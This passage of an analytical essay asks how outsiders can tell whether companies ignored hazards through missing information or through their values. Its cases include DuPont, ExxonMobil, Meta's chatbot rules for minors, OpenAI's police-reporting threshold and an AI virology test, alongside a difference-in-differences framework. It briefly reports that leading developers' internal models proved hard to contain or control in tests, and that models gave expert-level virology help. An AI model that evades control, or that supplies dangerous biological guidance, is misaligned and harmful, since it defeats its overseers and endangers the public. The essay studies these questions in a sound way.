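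DuPont also created gaps in the record. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. In 1991 executives turned down a request for further study of its effects and decided to do the study "after we are sued". A 1994 memo went out in numbered copies that recipients had to return for shredding. When a company behaves like this, the lack of a written admission that an executive knew something is poor evidence that the executive didn't know it.

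The finance blog Naked Capitalism, in criticism that appears in *Is #Pollution Value Maximizing ?*, objected that Shapira and Zingales had treated a problem of incentives as one of information. The objection was to their remedies, which include rewards for whistleblowers. It has some force, but Shapira and Zingales already connect incentives to information in their account, where outsiders knew little about PFOA because DuPont had a strong incentive to keep it that way.

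### ExxonMobil's projections

Shapira and Zingales had to interpret memos, but scientists at the oil company ExxonMobil left numerical forecasts, which are easier to check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that the company's researchers wrote or co-wrote for projections of global temperature. They then compared the projections with the warming that followed.

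Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for a projection no better than assuming no warming. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.15°C scores 75%. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 72%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

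Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023), in a conference abstract with the same title, conclude that by the 1980s the company "already knew" how much warming its products were likely to cause. ExxonMobil replied that people who say this are wrong. "Knew" is a strong word, because nobody could tell in 1982 which forecasts would prove accurate, and a scientist may make an accurate forecast without much confidence in it. Many of the projections appeared in journals, and some came from models that outsiders had built. The scores are good evidence that ExxonMobil's scientists shared the mainstream view of their field, but they don't show what its executives believed.

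The study gives more reason to distrust public statements as a source. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses Exxon of publicly exaggerating uncertainties and criticising climate models while its own data contradicted what it was saying. Anyone who relied on those statements to infer the company's internal estimate would have been badly wrong.

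If an AI developer's staff predicted, before each training run, how the new model would do on tests of dangerous skills, an investigator could compare their predictions with the results. Predictions that were consistently too low would suggest that the staff honestly tended to underestimate the hazard, especially if they had nothing to gain from guessing low.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and minors

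Two recent AI decisions have left unusually full public records, though neither is nearly as full as DuPont's. One is Meta's decision about what its chatbots could say to children. In August 2025 Reuters described Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could produce, a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". One passage allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

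Meta called the passage an error. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office found that inexplicable and pointed out that Meta revised the rules only after the press report. An error is possible. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reports that the document ran to 200 pages, and people who approve a document that long may not read every example. But Meta had the text all along, so the timing suggests either that publicity prompted the change or that the people in charge learned of the passage from a journalist.

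Court papers show that Meta's staff had discussed the wider subject earlier. New Mexico's attorney general, who is suing Meta, obtained staff emails and messages that became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that safety staff had warned that the companion chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. According to messages quoted in Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), the head of child safety policy wrote in January 2024 that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that played minors, and Meta's global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block them.

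The evidence about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is second-hand, since the state cited no message that he wrote. In February 2024 an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed", with an emphasis on choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the AI group had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The state alleges that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta says that the state picked documents selectively, and that even these show that he directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger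 users.

The messages show that people at Meta had thought of the hazard. In them, staff disagree about which conversations to allow, not about whether the chatbots could produce them, so better evidence of what the chatbots could do would not settle the disagreement. This suggests that values or incentives were the cause, if the second-hand accounts are accurate. But Zuckerberg may also have believed that milder romantic talk does teenagers little harm, which would be a factual belief rather than a value. None of the published messages includes anyone's estimate of that harm.

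### OpenAI and the account it had closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI closed the account after human reviewers looked at it, but decided not to tell the police, based on an explicit threshold. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, and then herself.

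After the shooting, OpenAI said that it refers users to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). It had not identified credible or imminent planning in this case. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, OpenAI sets a high threshold because alerting the police more widely could cause unintended harm. This concern is reasonable. If one in a hundred accounts like the shooter's belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would send the police to 99 harmless people for every attacker. A developer may set a high threshold because it cares about the people who would be wrongly reported.

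Accounts differ on what happened inside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. In The Standard's retelling, some employees urged the company's leaders to do so and the leaders decided against it. According to Fortune (2026), the group itself decided not to. The difference matters because leaders who overruled their experts may have had other priorities, whereas the group may simply have misjudged the risk if it made the decision itself.

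Thirty people who had been at the school sued OpenAI in September 2026. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their central allegation that the investigators recommended alerting the police and the team responsible for public relations overruled them. One complaint makes part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was absolutely false that the head of that team took part in the decision. He said the investigators report to him and that public relations played no role.

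In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its reporting criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had closed in June 2025. The evidence about that user is the same under both sets of criteria, so something else must explain the different decision. OpenAI may have learned from the outside experts it consulted that vague talk of violence is a better predictor than it had assumed, which would be new information. Or it may have become more willing to accept false alarms, which would be a lower action threshold.

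The date of the change would help decide between these. O'Leary wrote that the consultation began "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. But the letter gives no exact date for the new criteria, and it came two days after a meeting with four Canadian ministers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April, but that doesn't help, since people also apologise for honest mistakes.

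Outsiders have had trouble getting better evidence. Canada's AI Safety Institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), but protocols don't show how reviewers applied the rule to this account. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the user's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and it challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). These refusals look bad, but a company that faces dozens of lawsuits and has promised its users privacy might refuse whatever the documents contain.

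On 3 December a US judge ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation, and that the judge found neither argument sufficient. The release is due on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Messages stored on OpenAI's servers were not necessarily read by anyone at the company. For example, OpenAI says it discovered the user's second account only after the shooting. To learn what OpenAI believed in June 2025, an investigator would need the reviewers' notes and whatever they sent to their superiors.

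### Knowledge divided within a company

In all three companies, some of the people who saw a danger did not make the decisions. The table shows what the public record contains on each one.

| Decision | Who raised the alarm | Who decided | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1984 | The medical and legal departments | Heads of the business units | Memos to the executives and a written account of the meeting |
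| Meta, 2024 | Safety staff | Zuckerberg, according to the state | Other employees' accounts of his views |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Some of about a dozen staff | In dispute | Press reports and allegations |

Courts sometimes treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. An appeals court accepted this approach for a bank in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The approach stops a company from escaping blame by keeping each employee half-informed, but it works poorly for explaining a decision, because no single person may have held all of those beliefs. DuPont's toxicologists knew about the animal studies, but a business head who had read only the memo would have known only its reassuring consensus.

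AI developers are divided in the same way. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

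A news report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their models are unsafe would not show that the companies believe it. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and employees who talk to reporters may worry more than their colleagues do. Whether someone considers a model safe to release also depends partly on their standards for acceptable risk. An anonymous survey could separate standards from beliefs by asking each employee how likely a serious accident is and what likelihood they would accept. If the company then released the model anyway, the investigator would still have to find out whether the executives who approved the release had seen the answers.

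### How common ignorance and disagreement are

Where no internal records are available, research on similar people gives a rough idea of how often a lack of information is the cause. Most software relies on libraries, packages of code that other people maintain, and a flaw in a library can affect every project that uses it. Kula, German and colleagues (*Do developers update their library dependencies?*, 2018) examined more than 4,600 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 81.5% still used outdated libraries. Programmers whose projects had a vulnerable library were unlikely to respond to a security advisory about it. When the researchers surveyed some of those programmers, 69% said they had been unaware of the problem. Programmers also described updates as extra effort and added responsibility.

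So a public advisory can easily fail to reach the people it concerns. The 69% may be too high, because people are more comfortable saying they didn't know than that they couldn't be bothered. It is also a poor estimate for a large AI developer with a security team and a reporting address, though it may fit small companies that build on other people's models.

Someone can also receive a warning without the background to understand it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that explaining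 the basic concepts would help. It might, but the lack of concern may have come first, since people who already think the risk is small have little reason to read about it.

People who have heard the same arguments can still disagree widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups discussed the risk for weeks and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the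 best questions they found would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap.

Everyone in the study was estimating a probability, so a difference in how much they cared about catastrophe can't directly explain the gap. If two developers' estimates differed this much but they cared equally about the harm, one would be willing to pay about 167 times as much as the other for the same safeguard. An outsider would probably call the developer with the lower estimate reckless. Sharing evidence might not resolve the disagreement, at least not quickly, because the participants had already shared theirs. But the groups were small, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how often AI developers disagree this much.

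The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The institute's later paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), found little disagreement between experts and superforecasters about when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Two developers could likewise agree on when a capability will arrive but disagree about whether it will be dangerous, so an investigator should ask about the specific harm in the advisory and the period in which it might occur.

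## Using changes in evidence

An outsider who can't see a developer's estimate of a risk can still observe how the developer responds when the evidence about that risk changes. This requires a finding with a known date, alarming or reassuring, that reaches several developers and should shift their beliefs about the hazard. Suppose one developer already has a safeguard and another does not. If the second lacks it only because it thinks the hazard is unlikely, a strong alarming finding should lead it to add the safeguard. If it lacks the safeguard because it gives the harm little weight, the difference between the two developers should remain.

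### The comparison and its equation

Testers send the same dangerous requests to two developers' models before and after a finding. The first developer's model refuses 80% of them before and 85% after. The second developer's model refuses 40% before and 75% after. The first rose by 5 percentage points and the second by 35, so the second rose by 30 points more. Economists call this figure a difference-in-differences. With many developers and dates, they usually estimate it from an equation:

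Y_it = α_i + λ_t + β × (G_i × A_t) + ε_it

- Y_it is the response of developer i at time t, here the percentage of requests its model refuses.
- α_i is a constant for developer i, which absorbs anything about the developer that stays the same throughout the study.
- λ_t is the effect of date t on all developers alike, such as a new training technique that everyone adopts.
- G_i is 1 for a developer that lacked the safeguard before the finding and 0 for one that had it.
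- A_t is 1 after the finding and 0 before it.
- β is how much more the developers without the safeguard changed than the others. In the example it is 30.
- ε_it is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the textbook version, one group never receives the treatment. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) describes the assumption that the change in that group captures every influence on the outcome over time except the treatment. Every developer can read a public finding, so no such group exists. β then measures how differently two groups reacted, not how much the finding changed their behavior. If the finding led both developers to refuse 20 percentage points more often, β would be zero.

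Sorting developers by their starting level also introduces error, because a developer that scored badly in one round of tests may have been partly unlucky and will tend to score better in the next, regardless of what anyone publishes. An investigator can reduce this error by using an earlier round of tests to sort the developers and a later one as the baseline.

### What has to be true

The comparison assumes that the finding reached every developer, that it was equally relevant to all of them, and that no other change at the time affected one group more than the other.

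The first assumption was false for a month, because CERT/CC told five other developers about the two jailbreaks a month before it told X. An investigator who compared their responses during that month would have classed X as unmoved by the report, when X had not yet received it. The second assumption fails when researchers test only one developer's model, since the results are stronger evidence about that model than about its rivals. The third is the hardest to defend, because a frightening finding often coincides with lawsuits, new bills and product launches.

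The third assumption depends on a more general one, which economists call parallel trends. This is the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the finding. Nobody can observe that outcome, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the finding. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that the trends may still diverge afterwards for reasons other than the finding. According to *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), parallel movement beforehand is neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. The check also needs historical data, which are often missing for AI models that developers replace every few months.

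The comparison also depends on the scale used. Suppose one model's rate of harmful answers falls from 40% to 20% and another's from 10% to 5%. The first improved by 15 percentage points more than the second, but both halved their rate, so they improved equally in proportional terms. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) warns that trends which are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another, and that in most applications the estimate changes with the scale. The investigator should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, and report the results on the other scale as well.

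Even if every assumption holds, one finding can give only modest evidence, however clear the result looks, because there are very few developers to compare. With six developers, three in each group, there are 20 ways to choose three of them. So if reactions had nothing to do with the grouping, the three that moved most would still all fall in the expected group one time in 20.

### What the three developers would do

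The decision rule from earlier shows what the design can identify when all its assumptions hold. The harm is again 100 and the cost of acting is 2.5. Developers 1, 2 and 3 put the probability of the harm at 1%, 4% and 50% and weight the harm by 1, 0.25 and 0.02. Each therefore values acting at 1.0, which is less than the cost, so none acts.

Now a finding appears with a likelihood ratio of 4, which means that it is four times more probable if the hazard is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

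new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

where the odds are the probability that the hazard is real divided by the probability that it is not. Developer 1 moves from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99, which is a probability of 3.9%. It now values acting at 3.9 and acts. Developer 2 moves from 4% to 14.3%, values acting at 3.6 and also acts. Developer 3 moves from 50% to 80%, values acting at only 1.6 and still does nothing.

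The table shows the value of acting for findings of different strengths.

| Likelihood ratio | Developer 1 (weight 1) | Developer 2 (weight 0.25) | Developer 3 (weight 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Certainty | 100 | 25 | 2.0 |

The finding separates Developer 3, which would not act even if the harm were certain, from the other two. Developers 1 and 2 still respond almost identically, although one gives the harm four times as much weight as the other. A likelihood ratio of 4 roughly quadruples a low probability, so the expected harm rises from 1.0 to a little under 4 for both. Developer 1 acts once the likelihood ratio reaches 2.54 and Developer 2 once it reaches 2.67. Only a finding between those figures would make one act and not the other, and nobody can measure the strength of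 a finding that precisely. At low probabilities, then, thinking a harm unlikely and caring little about it look almost the same, even after the evidence changes.

A developer that still doesn't act may also have different reasons from Developer 3's. One that gives the harm its full weight but a probability of 0.1% would value acting at 0.4 after the same finding, and would need a likelihood ratio of about 26 before it acted. Similarly, if Developer 1 thought the researchers careless and treated their finding as having a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would value acting at 1.5 and do nothing. A gap that closes is therefore fairly good evidence that the lagging developer had been missing information, provided publicity didn't pressure it into acting, while a gap that stays open is weaker evidence about values.

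### Separating a low estimate from a low weight

With near-conclusive evidence, an investigator could tell all three developers apart. As the probability approaches 100%, the value of acting approaches the harm times the weight, so differences in belief stop mattering. The investigator could then compare the highest cost each developer would accept. If the only adequate response cost 40, Developer 1 would choose it but Developer 2 would not. However, near-conclusive evidence that a system can cause a catastrophe may not be available until the system has caused one.

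The investigator can work with weaker evidence by asking developers for their probabilities before and after the finding. If a developer doesn't act at one known probability but does act at a higher one, the first sets an upper limit on its weight and the second sets a lower limit. Suppose Developer 2 truthfully reports 4% before the finding and 14.3% after it. Its inaction at 4% implies a weight below 0.625, and its action at 14.3% implies a weight of at least 0.175. The same calculation puts Developer 1's weight between about 0.64 and 2.5. Because the two ranges don't overlap, the investigator can tell that Developer 1 cares more, which the responses alone would not have shown. The calculation only works if the cost of acting is known and stays the same before and after the finding.

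A third option is to use a public finding that some developers already knew about. For example, two developers might have identical values, but only one ran a private test last year, got an alarming result and added a safeguard. When outside researchers publish the same result, that developer learns nothing new and carries on as before, so it can serve as the comparison group that a public finding otherwise lacks. If the other developer then adds the safeguard, the earlier difference between them was probably due to information.

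One weakness of this approach is that developers choose whether to test. Developer 3 would see no point in testing, so the developers that already knew may also be the ones that cared more. Another is that publication puts pressure on any developer that lacks the safeguard. An investigator can reduce this second problem by checking whether the uninformed developer acted during the private notice period, before any press coverage, though it may have acted then because it expected the coverage.

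### Smoking after the Surgeon General's report

Health economists have used dated findings in this way for years. On 11 January 1964, the US Surgeon General published a report on the dangers of smoking. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

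Aizer and Stroud (2010), in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health*, studied who changed their behaviour after the 1964 Surgeon General's report on smoking. They used a survey of pregnant women at 12 urban medical centres between 1959 and 1966, which recorded smoking habits at the time rather than from memory. Nearly half of the 50,142 women in their main sample smoked. Before the report, women who had finished high school were about 5 percentage points less likely to smoke than those who had not. By 1966 the gap was close to 10 points. In a regression that allowed the gap to drift over time for other reasons, each additional year of schooling was associated with a chance of smoking that was 1.4 points lower before the report and 2.0 points lower after it.

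Several checks support the result. Aizer and Stroud found no break in smoking in 1964 when they divided the women by income or measured intelligence instead of education. Blood tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed an even larger change than the women's own reports, which is evidence against the possibility that educated women had only become more embarrassed to admit that they smoked. Among women with more than one pregnancy in the period, high school graduates cut their daily cigarettes by twice as much as those who had dropped out. However, Aizer and Stroud also cite an earlier study by de Walque that found no sudden break in 1964, based on people's later recollections of when they had smoked.

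The report had therefore widened the gap. Later data make it unlikely that the gap arose because less educated mothers cared less about their babies, although the data up to 1966 alone might have suggested that. In 1957 education made no difference to whether people believed that smoking causes heart disease. By 1969 it made a large difference, which grew until 1981 and had begun to shrink by 1990. The gap in smoking followed a similar path. Each additional year of schooling was associated with 0.21 fewer cigarettes a day in 1969, 0.48 fewer in 1980 and 0.14 fewer in 2006. The news seems to have reached educated women first and less educated women over the following decades.

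Aizer and Stroud acknowledge that their data can't show whether more educated people learned about the risks faster or acted faster on what they learned. They cite two studies from a later period, when most people already knew the risks. In those studies, differences in knowledge explained little of the education gap in smoking, but knowledge was associated with a larger change in behaviour among more educated people. The difficulty of acting mattered too. Among women who smoked at least a pack a day, who presumably found it hardest to quit, the report made no appreciable difference to the education gap.

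Other people's behaviour also affected the response. In cities where educated and less educated people lived mostly apart, women with four more years of schooling reduced their chance of smoking by nearly 4 points after the report. In less segregated cities the reduction was under 1 point. Neighbours may have passed on the news, or quitting may have been easier among people who were also quitting. Developers whose staff move between the same few companies could influence each other in both ways, so matching responses from two developers may not be independent evidence.

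### Surgeons who owned their clinics

Surgeons have a financial stake in operating, which pregnant women did not have in smoking. In 2002 a trial found that a common operation on arthritic knees worked no better than a sham operation. *Selective Hearing* (Howard, David and Hockenberry, 2017) examined records of the procedure in Florida from 1998 to 2010. Surgeons performed it less often after the trial, but the decline was smaller at physician-owned surgery centres.

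Owners of surgery centres earn more from each operation, and this incentive probably weakened their response to the evidence, but that doesn't tell us what they believed. Some may have accepted the trial and operated for the money. Others may have persuaded themselves that their own patients were exceptions. Surgeons who already had unusual faith in operating may also be more likely to buy a surgery centre, so ownership may partly reflect their earlier beliefs. The same three possibilities would arise if an AI developer responded weakly to a warning about the product that earns most of its revenue.

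### The vaccine scare and its reversal

The scare over the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is more useful here than the smoking and knee surgery cases because the evidence reversed instead of moving in one direction. In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper on twelve children that suggested a link between autism and a bowel disorder. At the press conference, the paper's lead author, Andrew Wakefield, recommended separate vaccines until research could rule out the combined one as a trigger. By 2003 a large body of research had found no link between the vaccine and autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

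*Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2008) studied 95 health districts in England from 1997 to 2005. It compared districts with more and fewer educated adults, allowing for fixed differences between districts and yearly changes common to all of them. The vaccine was free, so price can't explain why some parents refused it. Uptake fell everywhere, but by about 10 percentage points more among parents who had stayed in education until at least 19. Before the scare, these parents were about 7 points more likely than others to vaccinate, but from 2001 to 2003 they were 1 to 3 points less likely. By 2005, uptake was 84% in both groups.

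Most of the relative decline came in the first two years, when BBC News Online published only 15 articles on the subject. That fits the idea that educated parents take in health news sooner. It fits less well with the idea that they were only reacting to heavy publicity, which came later.

The alternative explanation, based on values, is that educated parents are less willing to take risks with their children's health. Anderberg and colleagues tested this with a separate survey of mothers, using smoking and drinking as signs of their attitude to risk. Adjusting for these habits reduced the education gap only slightly. But these signs are crude, since a mother may take risks with her own health that she would not take with her child's.

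The study also found that the scare spread to similar products but not to preventive medicine in general. Although Wakefield's claims were about the MMR, educated parents cut back on other childhood vaccines too, by about 6 or 7 points more than other parents. Attendance at cervical screening, however, moved in the opposite direction. An investigator of AI developers should look for both patterns, because if a developer tightens its rules on many unrelated hazards straight after a finding about one of them, the finding may not be the cause.

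The second pattern is that some parents took precautions that the main records missed. Parents could buy separate vaccines privately, for well over £200 a set. Of those who refused the MMR, about 45% bought the measles vaccine and about 24% the mumps vaccine. The health service recorded these children as not having had the combined vaccine. A developer can similarly respond to a finding in a way that the coder isn't tracking, for example by monitoring accounts more closely instead of changing the model.

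The recovery is less certain than the decline because Anderberg and colleagues had only two years of data for it, which they considered too little to show whether educated parents also returned to vaccination faster. The figures for each group are projections from a statistical model, since no district had only educated or only less educated adults. The survey of mothers confirmed the projection only for the height of the scare, when educated mothers were 2.5 percentage points less likely to vaccinate.

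In the United States, the reassuring research had a different effect. *Three Essays on the Economics of Child Health* (Vangjel, 2010) contains an early version of the main American study. The scare lowered uptake by about 2 percentage points overall, and by 1.75 points more among children of mothers with a college degree than among others. But at about the same time, public health insurance expanded, mostly for less educated families, and a separate scare arose over a mercury-based preservative that the MMR vaccine had never contained.

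To remove the influence of both, Vangjel looked only at children who had received all their doses of two other vaccines, and asked which of them had missed just the MMR. These children clearly had access to a doctor, and their parents did not object to vaccines in general. In this group, the extra decline among children of college-educated mothers was only 0.4 points. This is probably too low, because parents who skipped the MMR visit could also miss a polio dose due then, which would remove their children from the comparison. Still, changing the comparison shrank the estimate by more than three quarters. The timing also varied with the analysis. In one version the gap peaked in 2001 and was gone by 2003, while in another it was statistically clear only in 2003.

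The published version, *Information, education, and health behaviors* (Chang, 2018), reports that the gap was wider in states where the media paid more attention to the controversy, and persisted after researchers had refuted the link. *Confirmatory Bias in Health Decisions* (Qian, Chou and Lai, 2020) followed about 271,000 American children up to 2011 and found that the gap had grown wider.

Qian and colleagues then used disease rates, newspaper articles and online searches to measure how much alarming and reassuring information people encountered in each state and year. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in alarming information strengthened the college-educated mothers' relative reluctance by more than 35%, while the same increase in reassuring information weakened it by at most 10%. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to confirmatory bias, the tendency to read mixed evidence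 as support for what one already believes. Part of the difference may instead arise because mothers who already distrusted the vaccine probably searched online for autism more often, which would make those searches a result of distrust as well as a cause. The researchers also had to estimate the search figures for the years before 2004.

### The reversal test

These studies suggest testing whether a developer that tightened its safeguards in response to alarming evidence relaxes them in response to equally strong reassuring evidence. If it does, its decisions probably depend on its estimate of the risk. A developer that tightened its safeguards because of bad publicity would probably relax them when the publicity fades, whatever the evidence shows by then.

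A reassuring finding with a likelihood ratio of one quarter exactly cancels the earlier finding with a ratio of 4. Developers 1 and 2 return to valuing the safeguard at 1.0, and both drop it if keeping it still costs 2.5. Much weaker reassuring evidence would have been enough. Developer 1 drops the safeguard once the evidence is 1.6 times more probable without the hazard than with it, and Developer 2 does so once it is 1.5 times more probable. So the reversal test can identify a developer that responds to evidence, but neither it nor the alarming finding can distinguish a developer that thinks the harm is unlikely from one that cares little about it.

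Many developers will fail the test for innocent reasons, of which the most common is probably sunk cost. Suppose the safeguard's cost of 2.5 consists of 2.0 to build it and 0.5 to run it. Once the developer has built it, only the running cost affects the decision, so a safeguard worth 1.0 is worth keeping. Developer 1 would drop it only if the reassuring evidence were about eight times as likely without the hazard as with it.

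Reassuring results also tend to be weaker evidence than alarming ones. Suppose a test raises the alarm 60% of the time if a hazard is real and 5% of the time if it is not. An alarm then favours the hazard by a likelihood ratio of 12. A clean result is 95% likely without the hazard and 40% likely with it, so it favours safety by a ratio of only 2.4. If Developer 1 sees one alarm and then one clean result, its estimate rises from 1% to 10.8% and falls back only to 4.9%. This is still above its action threshold of 2.5%, so it should keep the safeguard. An outsider who assumed the two results cancelled out would wrongly accuse it of bias.

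Another reason for asymmetry is that AI models keep improving. If a model can help with something dangerous, its more capable successors probably can too, but a model's inability to help is much weaker evidence about the next one. A developer may therefore reasonably treat an alarming result as lasting and a reassuring one as temporary.

Precaution can justify keeping a safeguard even when the estimated risk has fallen below the threshold. A developer that keeps an unnecessary safeguard for another six months wastes some money but can still remove it later, whereas removing a necessary one may cause harm that it can't undo. It is therefore sensible to wait for a second reassuring study as long as the safeguard is cheap to run. Developers may also keep safeguards for less creditable reasons. Company lawyers may fear how removing one would look in court, and a developer may like a rule that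 its smaller rivals can't afford.

A developer that relaxes its safeguards soon after reassuring evidence but ignores equally strong alarming evidence is harder to excuse than one that does the opposite. Sunk cost and precaution can't be the reasons, because both favour keeping safeguards. Motivated belief would explain the pattern, and so would giving little weight to harm when safeguards are expensive to run. A staff shortage is also possible, since switching a filter off takes less work than building one. The developer may also have had good reason to trust the reassuring study's researchers more.

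To judge whether two findings are equally strong, the investigator should ask outside experts to estimate both likelihood ratios before any developer has responded. Otherwise the investigator may call a finding weak because a respected company ignored it. Suitable pairs are rare, because alarming and reassuring studies seldom test the same skill on comparable models. One rough pair, from research on biological weapons, is a 2025 finding about virology skills and a later laboratory trial.

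## A worked case: evidence on biological-weapons risk, 2025–2026

The virology finding came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the test with the Center for AI Safety and researchers at two universities. Leading AI models scored higher than specialists, and the team told AI developers months before it told the public. The case has a dated warning, several developers that received it, and a reassuring finding from 2026 to compare with it.

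### The virology test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts checked the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322 questions.

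To set a human baseline, the team gave virologists only questions in the fields they considered their strongest. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when compared on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. An older Google model, released in February 2024, had already outscored the median virologist.

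A developer could accept all of these figures and still think the hazard is small. The questions cover standard, everyday lab methods, and SecureBio left out the material it judged most dangerous. The answer key records what a few specialists agreed on, so a model may score well because it has learned the views of many scientists, not because it is better at virology than any of them. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would also have to carry out the advice by hand. SecureBio still recommended that public models stop giving expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm. An investigator can compare developers' responses with that specific request.

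### What developers said in April 2025

Chow reported the results and the developers' reactions for TIME in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI said it had added new safeguards to o3 and o4-mini, released the week before, and that the safeguards had blocked 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology in a thousand hours of testing. xAI had published a draft framework in February that mentioned the test and listed safeguards it might use. Anthropic had included its models' scores in recent system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) but had proposed no specific safeguard. Google declined to comment, and Chow reported no reaction from Meta or DeepSeek.

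On the response scale described earlier, OpenAI gets a 3 for a product change and xAI gets a 2 for a policy document. Anthropic gets a 2 at best, and Google gets an N. An investigator who stopped collecting evidence that week would have ranked Anthropic below OpenAI and no higher than xAI, and might have looked for reasons why Anthropic cared less.

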